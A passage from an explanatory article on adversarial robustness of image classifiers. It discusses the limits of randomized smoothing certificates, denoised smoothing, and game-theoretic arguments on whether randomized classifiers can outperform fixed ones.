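| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. The proof also covers only alterations of small Euclidean length. An attacker who changes every pixel value of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 makes an alteration of length 6.1, far beyond these radii. If every value changes equally, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to about a third of a brightness level each. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes that people would still ignore, such as a small rotation.

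The theorem makes no assumption about how the base classifier was trained. Its proof relies only on the noise at prediction, so it gives no certificate for a network that is trained with noise but used without it. Training with noise still matters in practice, because an ordinary network misclassifies most very noisy images, and then $p$ is too low to certify anything useful. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and a limit on the sum of all pixel changes (the $\ell_1$ norm). At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracy of standard smoothing was 69.8% with noise in training and 10.2% (about as good as guessing) without it.

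Newer systems often add a denoiser, which cleans the noisy image before an existing classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, with an ImageNet classifier that has 88.6% clean accuracy. The denoiser removes most of the noise, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to cope with it from scratch, but the denoiser can also introduce small errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these errors and reports significantly better robustness to Euclidean alterations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 49% from 2019 is therefore not the current limit.

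*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports the highest recent figures, 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison achieved 69.8% and 29.2%. These results aren't comparable with the ImageNet figures, because an $\ell_1$ radius allows fewer alterations than a Euclidean radius of the same size. The method also calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network, so a strict proof would need a bound on the approximation's error.

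### Can randomness beat every fixed classifier?

Dhillon and colleagues justify SAP with game theory. They treat attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and the best strategy in such games is often random. For example, an image might have one alteration that fools only classifier A, another that fools only classifier B, and none within the budget that fools both. A defender who always uses A loses to the first alteration, but one who picks A or B by a coin flip for each prediction loses only half the time, whichever alteration the attacker chooses.

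Choosing between two networks at random helps only if their weaknesses differ. Suppose an attacker can fool either network, A or B, on every image, and that on 90% of the images a single alteration fools both. The coin flip then helps only on the remaining 10%, where any alteration fools at most one network, so robust accuracy rises from 0% to 5%. Attacks transfer well between ordinary networks at the usual alteration sizes, so mixing such networks should improve robustness only slightly.

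The comparison so far is only with A and B, but the defender could use another fixed classifier. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, there is always a fixed classifier that does at least as well as the random one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers 1 for image $x$. If the true label is 1, the attacker looks for the altered image with the lowest value of $h$, written $h_{\min}$, and succeeds with probability $1 - h_{\min}$.

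A fixed classifier can instead answer 1 whenever $h(x)$ is greater than a threshold $s$. On an image labelled 1, the attacker can fool it exactly when $h_{\min} \le s$. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true for a share $1 - h_{\min}$ of them. The same reasoning applies to images labelled 0, using the highest value of $h$. The fixed classifiers' average error under attack, taken over all thresholds, therefore equals the random classifier's, so at least one threshold does as well or better.

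With A and B, a threshold below 1/2 makes the classifier answer 1 if either of them does. No alteration fools both, so this classifier is always right on images labelled 1, but the attacker can fool it on images labelled 0. If the two labels are equally common, it is wrong half the time under attack, just like the coin flip. To use this result, a defender still has to estimate $h$ from many draws, which again produces the nearly deterministic vote.

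Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that, under mild conditions on the data, a random classifier can outperform any fixed one. Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues later proved that for two classes some fixed classifier always matches or beats a random one. The results differ because Pinot and colleagues penalise the attacker for altering an input, which the threshold argument in the later proof doesn't allow for. If a successful attack is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.6, attacking is worthwhile when success is certain but not when the chance of success is one half.
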